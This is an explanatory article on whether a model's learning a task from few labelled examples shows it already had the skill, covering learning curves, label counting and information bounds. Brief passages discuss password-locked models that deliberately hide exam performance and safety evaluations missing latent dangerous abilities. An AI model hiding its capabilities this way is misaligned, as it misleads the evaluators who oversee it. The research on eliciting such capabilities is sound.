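# Learning from few labels as evidence that a pretrained model already had a skill

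## The argument from few labels to existing knowledge

Label efficiency measures how few labelled examples a machine-learning model needs to reach a stated accuracy on unseen examples of a task. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often need only a few dozen. Many researchers infer from this that the model already had the skill and the examples only brought it out. This inference matters in AI safety research, where people want to know what a model can do beyond what it shows.

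### Basic terms

A language model starts as a network of numerical weights with random values. In pretraining, its developers adjust those weights on a very large body of text until the network predicts the next word well. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training, usually for one task. The fine-tuning data here consist of inputs, such as sentences or exam questions, each paired with a label that gives the correct answer, often just yes or no.

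A model that gets its training examples right may have memorised them. Researchers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and report the share of these that the model gets right, which is called held-out accuracy. If half the held-out answers are yes and half are no, guessing scores 50%, so an accuracy of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than guessing.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a pretrained model on 8 labels, then fine-tunes fresh copies of the same pretrained model on 16 and 32, and plots held-out accuracy against the number of labels. This plot is a learning curve, which *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes as performance on new data against the size of the training set. Engineers also call a plot of performance against training time a learning curve. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes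 the two, and only the curve over examples bears on the argument from few labels. Labels to threshold is the smallest number of labels at which that curve reaches a chosen accuracy. The saturation point is the number of labels beyond which more labels barely improve held-out performance.

Some of these curves are very steep. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, on a yes/no version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, were enough for 92% accuracy. On the same task, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, though they brought out most of the knowledge of the much larger Llama-3-70B.

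### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy through elicitation or teaching. Elicitation makes the model use an ability it already has, which prompting (wording the request well) can also do. Teaching gives the model an ability it lacked. A latent competence is an ability that a model has already learned in training but does not show by default.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested models' grammar in two ways, using pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". One was to measure directly whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. The other was to ask the model whether a sentence is good English. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) explains that the direct measurement can be trusted because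 the probability is by definition the model's likelihood of producing the string, and the two sentences differ in a single feature. Across six models, Hu and Levy found that direct measurement generally did as well as asking or better, and concluded that a model's failure to answer the question is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammar. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that the extra demands of a question can hide the abilities of small models in particular.

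If a pretrained language model judges the grammar of new sentences well after fine-tuning on thirty sentences labeled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the natural interpretation is that the labels elicited a skill it already had. The model's probabilities already separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the labels indicated that the task was to judge grammar rather than politeness or truth. If the sentences had come from a language absent from the pretraining text, it would look much more as though fine-tuning had taught the model the skill.

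Even this example is ambiguous. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) raises the possibility, without settling it, that a model judges sentences using different knowledge from what it uses to produce them. The knowledge used for judging may be closer to knowing a bread recipe or a chess opening. If so, thirty labels might bring out what the model has absorbed *about* grammar, but not the competence that the probabilities measure.

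Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer an informal test for whether outside help elicits a capability or supplies it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A reasonable prompt must not itself supply the capability. For translating French words into English, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. This definition of possession leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning can easily bring out. Latent competence is a wider term that includes them, so applying it requires deciding how many labels would supply the skill, as the dictionary does, rather than elicit it.

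Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, replace the sharp line with degrees of reach. Their starting point is a formula for training that stays close to the pretrained model:

$$q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the pretrained model's probability of giving response $y$ to input $x$, $R$ is the score that the training signal gives that response, $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, and $q$ is the probability after training. This kind of training multiplies existing probabilities, so a rare response can become common if its score is high enough, but a response that starts at practically zero stays near zero. Li and Liu accordingly sort behaviours into basins, which the model produces under ordinary sampling; tails, which appear only after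 many attempts; and barriers, which the model reaches only through a series of unlikely steps. They call it elicitation when training makes a basin behaviour more reliable or a tail behaviour more frequent, and creation, their word for teaching, when training extends what the model can practically reach. They add that a gain in performance alone does not show which of these happened.

The scheme fits written answers better than yes/no labels. A model can produce both "yes" and "no" before any fine-tuning, so the probability of a single output is weak evidence of whether the model can pair outputs with inputs correctly across thousands of inputs.

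### The argument in premises

Mallen and Belrose state the argument outright. They often saw a few dozen or a few hundred question–answer pairs lead a model to answer new and semantically unrelated questions with better than trivial accuracy. The best explanation, in their view, is that the pretrained weights already approximately encode the function from questions to correct answers. They also concede that it can be unclear when fine-tuning brings out an ability and when it adds one. In premises, the argument runs:

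1. After fine-tuning on N labels, the model was accurate on new examples of the task.
2. N labels are too few to teach the skill to a model that lacked it.
3. So the model had the skill before fine-tuning.

The argument is that pretraining must have supplied whatever the few labels could not have. A parallel argument is based on the number of parameters trained rather than the number of labels. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Such a small change seems unlikely to encode much of a new skill.

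Mallen and Belrose's version of the argument depends heavily on the word "unrelated". Ten exam questions on chemistry and law cannot contain the date of a treaty, so if the fine-tuned model answers a question about the treaty correctly based on its content, the date came from somewhere else. The argument is therefore strong for isolated facts, but it is weaker for rules. Someone who learns from thirty examples that English verbs agree with their subjects can apply the rule to any number of unseen sentences. Success on new examples then leaves open whether the labels taught the rule, and the argument depends entirely on premise 2.

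Premise 2 fails when the task is easy. If the right answer depends on something simple, such as whether a review contains the word "terrible", a few dozen labels may be enough to teach the task to a network that has never seen text. One check is to train a baseline with the same architecture on the same labels, starting from random weights. If the baseline also becomes accurate, the small number of labels is no evidence of prior skill.

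Premise 1 can fail because of a shortcut, which is a surface feature that lets a model predict the labels without the skill the task is meant to test. In a set of exam questions, for instance, the correct answers might tend to be longer. The held-out examples usually come from the same collection and share this feature, so relying on it raises held-out accuracy too. The argument needs premise 1 to be true of both accuracy and the skill, but in this case it is true only of accuracy.

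Pretraining may also make a network quicker to train on almost anything. This would also undermine premise 2, and an untrained baseline will not reveal it. Such a baseline can show that N labels are too few for a network with random weights, but the premise requires that they be too few for a *pretrained* network that lacks this one skill, which is much harder to find or build. Part of the difference between the two networks is inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training labels. Every learner has some, even an untrained one, and pretraining changes it. A learner biased towards the right kind of rule needs fewer labels to learn it, whether or not it had that rule beforehand.

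Finally, bad measurement can make premise 1 false. The true N may be larger than the reported one if researchers used additional labels to decide when to stop training; Mallen and Belrose count those labels in their budget. A lucky draw of training examples or a small held-out set can inflate the accuracy measured at a single point on the learning curve. Accuracy also does not always rise with the number of labels, as Loog and Viering (2022) document in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, so one good result at N = 32 does not establish the shape of the curve at smaller or larger N. In the GPT-4o-mini case, Mallen and Belrose name several possible confounders, including optimisations inside OpenAI's service and earlier post-training that may have made MMLU especially easy to elicit.

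### Why the answer matters

One research programme depends on the argument being sound. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) ask how people could supervise a future model that is more capable than they are, when they can no longer reliably tell its good work from its bad. They hope that a weak supervisor only needs to elicit what the model already knows, without teaching it anything. In their experiments, weaker models stood in for the human supervisors, and the stronger models usually outperformed the models that labelled their training data. The supervisor's limits matter less if a few imperfect labels can elicit an existing skill, because a model that has to learn the skill from those labels is far more likely to inherit the supervisor's mistakes.

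Safety evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release, and an ability that does not show up in the test may be either absent or latent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a measure in bits of what fine-tuning adds, points out that the two cases can look identical before any fine-tuning. Bringing out a latent ability may take only minimal data and computing power, which puts it within reach of people with few resources, while an absent one has to be taught. *Bits That Count* makes the same point about risk and reports that a single training example is sometimes enough to bring out an ability the model already has. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have repeatedly elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release.

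If a model is still inaccurate after N labels, it does not follow from the original premises that the skill is absent, though an evaluator looking for reassurance would want to conclude this. A model can have a skill and still be slow to show it. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, needed a few hundred examples to recover most of the exam performance they had deliberately hidden in a model.

### Three conclusions that sound alike

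Even if both premises hold, "the model had the skill before" can describe quite different states of the pretrained model, which are easy to confuse. Burns and colleagues begin with the intuition that strong models have "good representations of the tasks we care about". Two sentences later, they describe the supervisor's job as eliciting "what the strong model already knows". Having good representations of a task is a weaker condition than knowing how to do it, and a model that has only the parts of the skill falls between the two.

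The strongest conclusion is that the model already had the finished skill, meaning that it worked out the right answer from the input and lacked only the instruction or format to report it. Mallen and Belrose make this kind of claim about an encoded function. Donoway and colleagues describe how so few labels could then be enough: if the only uncertainty is which of a small set of abilities the task calls for, one well-chosen example may rule out all the others. A finished skill should also be detectable without fine-tuning. Some reasonable prompt, or a comparison of probabilities like the one for grammar, should come close to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, although failing to find such a prompt proves little.

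Alternatively, the model may have had the parts of the skill without having combined them. For example, a model asked whether a recipe is safe for someone with a nut allergy might reliably state that marzipan contains almonds and that almonds are nuts, yet still approve a cake with marzipan icing because nothing in its training led it to combine the two facts for this purpose. Fine-tuning then does teach the model something, but only how to combine what it already knows. Before fine-tuning, the model would answer questions about each part well, but not questions about the whole. In Li and Liu's terms, the finished behaviour might be behind a barrier even though every step towards it is familiar.

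The weakest of the three is that the model had representations in which the skill is easy to learn. The network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, which can be pictured as a point in space. If pretraining has put recipes with nuts on one side of that space and recipes without nuts on the other, a handful of labels is enough to place a boundary between them. But the model had not drawn that boundary before fine-tuning, and its behavior may not have depended on it. Other labels on the same recipes (vegetarian or not, cheap or expensive) might have produced a different skill just as quickly, and it would be a stretch to say that the model already had all of those skills.

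The difference between a finished skill and representations that only make the skill easy to learn matters to an evaluator because it determines who could use a dangerous ability. Anyone who can prompt the model may be able to use a finished skill, but if the model has only the representations, someone with fine-tuning access must first supply the labels. The difference also affects what a weak supervisor's labels do. If the model already has the skill, labels that are right more often than not may be enough to indicate which skill is wanted. If it has only good representations, the labels determine where the decision boundary goes, and the supervisor's consistent mistakes can become part of that boundary.

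## How the curves are measured and what they show for large models

The argument from few labels starts from two measurements, the number of labels N and the held-out accuracy after training on them. Both depend on the experiment as well as the model. For example, changing the output layer can shift N by hundreds even if the pretrained weights stay the same.

### Drawing a curve

*Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) applies the whole procedure on a small scale, to one person's inbox. Lucca fine-tuned two language models to sort emails by type, such as offers or spam, and to answer four other questions about each message, such as whether it needed a reply. The inbox's owner had labelled 722 emails.

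Lucca set aside 135 emails as a fixed test set and never used them to make training decisions. Messages from the same conversation all went to the same side of the split, because a model that has trained on one message may recognise the reply to it. From the remaining 587 emails, Lucca drew subsets of 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400, each containing all the smaller ones. Going from 100 labels to 200 therefore adds new emails without replacing the old ones, so luck in the draw has less influence on the difference between the two points. At each size, Lucca trained a fresh copy of the same starting model, then repeated the series with a second random seed, which produced different subsets. The curve plots the mean of the two runs, with a band showing the spread between them.

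The smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, correctly identified the type of 49% of the test emails after 50 labels, less than the 58.5% it would have scored by always answering with the most common type. Its accuracy rose to 67% at 100 labels and 78% at 300, then fell from 78.5% at 400 to 74% with all 587. The test set has only 135 emails, so each one accounts for 0.74 percentage points, and the fall amounts to about six emails. Lucca puts the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 73% at about 15 points wide. Averaging over more seeds would reduce the random variation from training, but not the uncertainty from testing on this particular sample of emails.

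### Choices that move the curve

A pretrained language model ends in an output layer that gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. A researcher who wants a yes/no classifier can keep this layer and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", usually after a prompt that states the question. The researcher can instead replace the output layer with a classification head, a new layer with random weights and one output per class. Training the head then takes some of the N labels, in addition to those needed to adapt the model.

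Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, estimated how many fewer labels a model needs when it is fine-tuned with a prompt instead of a new head. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, both ways on training sets from 10 examples upwards, with four runs at each size. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the prompted model needed on average about 750 fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it needed about 3,500 fewer. But for judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it needed about 420 more.

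Le Scao and Rush also replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so the model had to learn from the labels what each name stood for. On MNLI, the prompt still kept almost all of its advantage over a new head. On CB, which has only 250 training examples, the advantage fell from 90 labels' worth to 12. The meaning of the answer words therefore seems to matter most when labels are scarce, which is where the argument from few labels applies. Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) point out in *oLMpics* that testing a model at zero labels is meaningless if its output layer is still random, so using a new head also removes a useful point from the curve.

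Scores also depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training set. Ten examples in a single pass give at most ten updates, so a poor score may reflect too little training rather than too few labels. Le Scao and Rush used a low learning rate and at least 250 updates, sometimes more than 100 epochs, because results with a new head varied considerably between runs. When comparing models of different sizes, Mallen and Belrose copied the rule they believed OpenAI's fine-tuning service followed. For n examples, it makes 100/n passes, rounded up, if n is below 30, and three passes if n is between 30 and about 4,000. With one example per update, 10 labels give 100 updates and 32 labels give 96, but 256 labels give 768, so the model gets more training as well as more data toward the right of such a curve.

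Lucca used the same learning rate and three-epoch limit at every size instead of retuning. This makes the points easier to compare, though settings that suit 587 labels may work poorly for 50.

Some researchers also adjust the curve after the runs are finished. For each number of labels, Le Scao and Rush plot the best result from that number or any smaller one, so their curves never fall. This makes sense for someone choosing a model to use, who would keep the better one anyway. But it is too generous as evidence of what N labels do, because it hides the dips and the best of several runs is a poor guide to a typical one.

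### Counting every label

If a researcher trains on 32 labels but picks the prompt, learning rate and stopping point by checking accuracy on 500 others, the result depends on 532 labels. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the researcher makes every choice using only the training examples.

Perez and colleagues tested how well five solved examples can guide the choice of a prompt. They gave nine GPT models a fact-completion task, such as naming the city where Dante was born, and chose among several candidate prompts by cross-validation, which tests on each example in turn while using the other four. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt, which they identified with held-out labels, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best.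 A second selection rule, related to prequential code length, scored each example using only the examples before it and did about as well.

The same problem appeared in fine-tuning. ADAPET, a leading method at the time, trained on 32 examples per task but relied on validation labels to choose when to stop training and how many words to mask. Across eight language tasks, the best of 16 combinations of these settings averaged 77.2 points. Combinations chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples averaged 73.0, slightly below the 73.9 average for a random choice. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better than at random would take several thousand examples.

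Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influences any decision about the learning method, including its prompts, settings and architecture. By this standard, Le Scao and Rush's horizontal axis undercounts the labels, because it leaves out the 50 to 500 per task that they kept for development. On one reading task, the result plotted at 10 labels relied on another 50 for development.

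Lucca includes the validation labels for early stopping (ending training when validation performance stops improving) in the stated label budget, as do Mallen and Belrose. This leaves few labels for validation when the budget is small. Lucca reserved 10% of each budget, so at 50 labels the decision to stop depended on about five emails. Mallen and Belrose's count still omits some labels by the strictest standard, because they tuned their learning rates on labels from two datasets. One of these, BoolQ, is also among their tasks, although they leave it out of the averages in their main comparisons.

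Some uncounted labels weaken the argument less than others. Picking one of 16 settings can give the model little information about the content of a task, so the 500 labels in the example above taught it less than 500 training labels would have. But the choice can turn a failed run into a successful one, and the published curve then describes a procedure that nobody with only 32 labels could have followed.

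### Three summary numbers

Curves are hard to compare by eye, so researchers reduce them to single numbers. Labels to threshold is the most direct, because it puts a value on the N in the argument. Talmor and colleagues use two others. One is the maximum accuracy anywhere on the curve. The other is an average that gives more weight to the points where N is small, because those points say more about what the model had before fine-tuning. If $a_i$ is the accuracy at the $i$-th training size and $w_i$ is a weight that falls steadily as the size grows, the weighted average is

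$$\text{WS}=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Consider two invented models tested on a balanced yes/no task:

| Labels | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Both have a maximum accuracy of 0.90, so this number does not separate them. At a threshold of 0.80, A needs 16 labels and B needs 128, eight times as many. For the weighted average of A, the products of weight and accuracy add up to 17.01:

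$$\text{WS}_A=\frac{4.20+4.00+3.44+2.67+1.80+0.90}{21}=\frac{17.01}{21}=0.81$$

The corresponding sum for B is 12.60, which gives 0.60.

The labels-to-threshold measure depends heavily on the threshold chosen. A's eightfold advantage shrinks to twofold at 0.90, where A needs 128 labels and B needs 256. The measure is also only as precise as the training-set sizes tested allow. B passes 0.80 somewhere between 65 and 128 labels, but the curve doesn't show exactly where. Le Scao and Rush avoid choosing a threshold by averaging the horizontal gap between two curves over all the accuracies that both reach. Their figure of 750 labels for BoolQ is such an average.

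The weighted average depends on which sizes the researcher tested and how steeply the weights fall, so values from different studies are not comparable. Maximum accuracy is only the highest point measured, and estimating where the curve would level off requires fitting a function to it. None of the three numbers reflects how confident the model was in its answers, which prequential code length takes into account.

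In one of Talmor and colleagues' experiments, models had to fill in "younger" or "older" in sentences comparing two people's ages. They were trained on ages from 43 to 120 and tested on ages from 15 to 38. RoBERTa-large and a version of BERT both reached a maximum accuracy of 100%, but RoBERTa-large's weighted average was 98% and BERT's was 82%. This is in line with their scores before any fine-tuning, which were 98% and 70%.

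Different measures can also favor different learners. Lucca compared the language models with a simple classifier that weighs words and short strings of letters and has no pretraining. On email type, the classifier passed 70% at 100 labels and the 0.8-billion-parameter language model at 200. At a threshold of 75%, the language model needed 300 labels and the classifier 400. The language model also had the higher maximum (78.5% against 75.2%), but the classifier had the higher average with the weights from the table above (0.71 against 0.66). Given the width of the confidence interval, the only difference that may be secure is the one at 50 labels, where the classifier scored 68% and the language model 49%.

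### Mallen and Belrose's curves

The study that states the argument from few labels most openly, by Mallen and Belrose, is mainly about how to spend a labelling budget when good labels are expensive and unreliable ones are cheap. They turned seven standard language tests into yes/no tasks, covering reading comprehension, school science, social situations, plausible endings to a story and grammar. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, produced the unreliable labels. They gave a second model, usually Llama-3 8B, a new head and trained it first on the unreliable labels and then on the good ones.

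The reported results are for the best mix of good and unreliable labels at each budget, so good labels alone could not have done better. On the average of three tasks, with unreliable labels at half the price of good ones, a budget that would buy 17 good labels left the model at 50%, no better than guessing. The figure rose to 63% with a budget for 257 good labels, 80% for 1,025 and 87% for 4,097. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised the result at the 257-label budget to 73%, although it varied by about 10 points from seed to seed.

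Accuracy rises more slowly on these curves than the phrase "a few dozen labels" suggests. Mallen and Belrose claim only that a few dozen or a few hundred examples lead to better than trivial accuracy, and their results for this model and training method fit a few hundred better than a few dozen.

The fast curve comes from Mallen and Belrose's comparison of model sizes on MMLU, where GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels but even 1,024 were not always enough for Llama-3-8B. The comparison of Llama-3-8B with the more successful Llama-3-70B is cleaner. Both were base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, and both received a new head and followed the same rule for epochs. The larger model also ran with compressed weights and half the learning rate, but these differences probably matter less. Mallen and Belrose call the result weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples.

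Mallen and Belrose suggest that GPT-4o-mini's size may explain the result, but they also list OpenAI's optimisations, post-training and the existing output layer as possible confounders. They could not attach a new head to a commercial model, so they took its answer from the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". Le Scao and Rush's results suggest that using the existing output layer could by itself reduce the number of labels needed by hundreds. The gap between 10 labels and more than 1,000 therefore does not establish a hundredfold difference in how ready the models' knowledge was.

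Because GPT-4o-mini already has an output layer, it can also be tested before it is fine-tuned on any labels. If it already scores close to 92% on these questions, the ten labels barely changed its accuracy, and the curve shows little more than prompting the model would.

Mallen and Belrose call these tasks elicitation because the models answered semantically unrelated questions. This reason is weakest for their grammar task, where new sentences follow the same rules as the training sentences. They also use no untrained baseline, and they concede that most abilities in current language benchmarks are well represented in pretraining text. They therefore have few tasks, if any, where the model clearly lacked the skill and a slow curve could serve as a contrast.

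### Sixty examples for question answering

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, come closer to testing the argument directly, because they measured what each model knew before they fine-tuned it. They tested four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2 families on facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a village is in. For each fact, they wrote 21 incomplete sentences, such as "Painblanc is located in", and had the base model complete each one ten times. They used the share of the 210 completions containing the right answer to measure how well the model had memorised the fact. They then sorted the facts into five levels, from never right to right more than three-quarters of the time.

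They fine-tuned each model on question–answer pairs from one level at a time, using six training set sizes, from 60 pairs to all available pairs. Most models were at or near their best with 60 pairs, and did worse with 960 or more. The 60 pairs covered 12 topics about places, with about five pairs per topic. They trained for a single pass in batches of 16, so 60 pairs gave only four updates to the weights.

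The accuracy of the fine-tuned models closely followed what they had already memorised. After training on 60 pairs from the best-memorised level, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 92% of the test questions at that level, but only 0.2% of the questions about facts it had never completed correctly. Qwen-2-7B scored 96% and 0.2%. The same pattern held on questions from 12 topics that were absent from training. This is strong evidence for elicitation, because the sentence completions had shown what the models knew before fine-tuning. The labels mostly taught the models to answer a question with a short fact.

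Training Qwen-2-7B on facts it did not know raised its accuracy on unknown facts to about 8%, perhaps because it guessed more often and some places are easy to guess. It also lowered accuracy on well-memorised facts from 96% to 73%. A model's score after 60 labels therefore depends partly on which 60 they are. Ye and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random draws, and for Llama-2-13B on topics absent from training, the standard deviation across draws reached 18 percentage points.

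The title's claim holds for these models and this kind of question, with two qualifications. Sixty pairs was the smallest amount tried, so the true number of labels to threshold could be much lower. Also, "sufficient" means enough to bring out what the model already knows, and accuracy after 60 pairs was mostly around 50% when averaged equally over the five levels. By Perez and colleagues' standard, there is also some hidden labelling, since sorting facts by level requires the correct answer to each one. But 60 pairs were enough at every level, so the hidden labelling affects the advice on which pairs to choose more than the main result.

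### Newer curves

More recent work on a wider range of tasks shows that fast curves are far from universal. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, with 50 to 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped at 50 examples on some tasks, while on others it barely moved at first and then rose sharply. Most tasks had levelled off by 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The exceptions included MMLU, which GPT-4o-mini seemed to master with ten labels. Even with 10,000 examples, the Llama model stayed below about 75% of human performance on it. The test format differed from Mallen and Belrose's, but the result agrees with theirs for a model of this size.

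A task's accuracy before fine-tuning did not reliably indicate how many labels the model would need. Tasks with similarly low starting scores could have very different curves. This could be because the model already had the skill for some of these tasks but not others, or because some tasks are easier to learn.

Je and Raffel found a better predictor in the gradients of individual examples, which are the directions in which each example would push the model's weights. They measured how closely the gradients agreed across 32 labelled examples on which the model was unsure. Tasks with greater agreement were learned faster, with a rank correlation of 0.675 across the 30 tasks. They had expected tasks with irregular or varied examples to need more labels. On that view, fast learning may mean only that all the examples require the same correction. But the gradients would also agree if the model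 already had the skill and only the format of its answers needed correcting, so the correlation is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvLunch*, deliberately changed label efficiency by giving models extra training before they saw any labels. They used Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B as agents that worked through tasks in several steps by querying databases and running code. In the warm-up, a program combined random database operations and recorded the result, and the agent had to find operations that would reproduce it. Nobody wrote questions or labels for this stage. Liu and colleagues then trained both the original and the warmed-up models on annotated data-analysis tasks. The original models needed 8 to 32 times as many annotated examples to match the warmed-up models' performance at their smallest training budget.

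Liu and colleagues measured each point on their curves by taking a snapshot of a continuing run after 1, 2, 4, 8 or more examples, instead of starting a fresh run for each N. Labels and training time therefore increase together, so the curves partly reflect training time. But both versions of the model went through the same procedure, and Liu and colleagues repeated it with three seeds, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

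The warm-up raised the models' accuracy on 208 held-out warm-up tasks from 28% to 46%. It excluded the databases and tables used for evaluation, and its random operations rarely resembled a question anyone would ask. The warmed-up models still needed far fewer labels to learn the data-analysis tasks, which they had never practised, because they had practised the related skill of exploring a database. Their fast curves alone therefore don't show that they could already do those tasks.

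## How much a few dozen labels can convey

Premise 2 is that N labels are too few to teach the skill. Counting the possible label sequences helps make this more precise. There are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible sequences of 32 yes/no labels. Suppose a researcher fixes everything else about the training run, including the pretrained model, the 32 inputs, their order and the random seed. Each sequence then produces one fine-tuned model, so training can produce at most $2^{32}$ different models. In this sense, N binary labels carry at most N bits.

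A record of what the fine-tuned model can do may take many more bits. Consider 1,000 yes/no exam questions whose answers are balanced and unrelated to one another. A complete answer key is 1,000 bits long. A key that may be wrong on 10% of the questions still takes about 531 bits, because each answer requires $1-h(0.1)$ bits, where

$$h(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability $q$, meaning the average number of bits it takes to report that outcome. If a model answers 90% of these questions correctly after training on 32 labels, at least 499 of the 531 bits came from the inputs or from the model's inductive bias, which includes whatever pretraining left in the weights.

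The inputs can also carry a lot of information. Thirty-two exam questions reveal the language, subjects and style of the test. If the inputs fall into two obvious groups, a learner may find the groups without any labels and need only one label to learn which group is "yes". Choosing the training examples by hand adds more information. But none of this supplies facts that the training questions never mention, so the missing information about those facts must have been in the pretrained weights. The calculation is much less convincing for rules, because 32 bits might be enough to specify one short rule that determines all 1,000 answers.

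N binary labels carry at most N bits. If 90% of the labels are "yes", each carries only 0.47 bits on average. A label with four equally likely options carries 2 bits, and a written answer can carry many more, so the 60 question–answer pairs in Ye and colleagues' experiment can carry more than 60 bits. The information from hidden labels can be bounded in the same way. A researcher who uses 500 validation labels to pick one of 16 training settings passes at most 4 bits to the model, since $\log_2 16=4$.

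### A guarantee for learners that fit their labels

A standard result in learning theory gives a number of labels that is always enough. Suppose a learner has a finite list $H$ of candidate rules, fixed before it sees any labels, and one of them is right. It receives N randomly drawn, correctly labelled examples and picks any rule that fits them all. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new examples. A bad rule fits one random label with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all N labels with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the labels is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Keeping this chance at or below $\delta$ requires

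$$N\;\geq\;\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With 64 labels, a tolerated error of 10% and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon N$ is 6.4 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0. That leaves 3.4 for $\ln|H|$, or about 30 candidate rules.

| Labels | Candidate rules the guarantee covers | Rules that N bits could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 64 | 30 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
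| 256 | 6.6 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

With 32 labels, the guarantee covers only a learner that has a single candidate rule and therefore nothing to learn. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so a neural network that succeeds with 64 labels need not have already narrowed the vast number of rules it can represent to about 30. The bound allows for every bad rule being wrong only slightly more than 10% of the time, which makes bad rules hard to catch. If every wrong rule is wrong half the time, each label eliminates about half of those that remain, and the same 64 labels cover about 9 × 10¹⁷ rules.

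Real learners also favor some candidate rules over others. Suppose a learner gives each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing any labels, with the weights adding up to 1. The same proof then works with $\ln(1/P(h))$ in place of $\ln|H|$, even if the list of rules is infinite. With 64 labels, the guarantee holds for any rule that fits them and had a weight of at least 1/30.

When a network with so many possible rules becomes accurate after a few dozen labels, it must have strongly favoured the right kind of rule beforehand. Statisticians call this preference a strong prior, and it need not come from knowledge of the subject. For example, a program might label medical texts using just one of 15 surface features, such as length or number of commas. Each feature can count for "yes" or for "no", so the program has 30 possible rules. If length happens to determine the labels, 64 examples guarantee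 the program 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, although it knows nothing about medicine. A pretrained network would need the same number of labels whether it favoured the right rule because it knows medicine or because it generally favours rules about length, tone or single words.

### Whether one label can give many bits

Donoway and colleagues object that a binary label can provide more than one bit. They describe a learner with $m$ equally likely rules and an example whose label only one of those rules predicts. Seeing the label identifies the right rule, so the learner's uncertainty falls from $\log_2 m$ bits to zero. They add that the mutual information between the label and the rule, $I(Y;h)$, can be as large as $\log m$ even when the label's entropy is small.

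They are right about the single surprising label. Take 1,024 rules and an input for which one rule predicts "yes" and the other 1,023 predict "no". If the label is "yes", the learner gains 10 bits. But the learner should expect this to happen only once in 1,024 times. Otherwise the label is "no", which rules out one candidate and is worth about 0.0014 bits. The average gain is

$$\tfrac{1}{1024}\times 10+\tfrac{1023}{1024}\times 0.0014\approx 0.011\ \text{bits}$$

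A label that is "yes" once in 1,024 times has an entropy of about 0.011 bits. A binary label conveys more on average when it splits the candidate rules evenly, but that average is never more than one bit.

The statement about mutual information is therefore wrong. Mutual information is an average over the labels and cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a label with small entropy cannot have large mutual information with the rule. The input could carry additional bits if someone who knew the right rule had chosen it, for instance by picking the one case where only that rule predicts "yes". Donoway and colleagues exclude this by assuming that examples are drawn at random.

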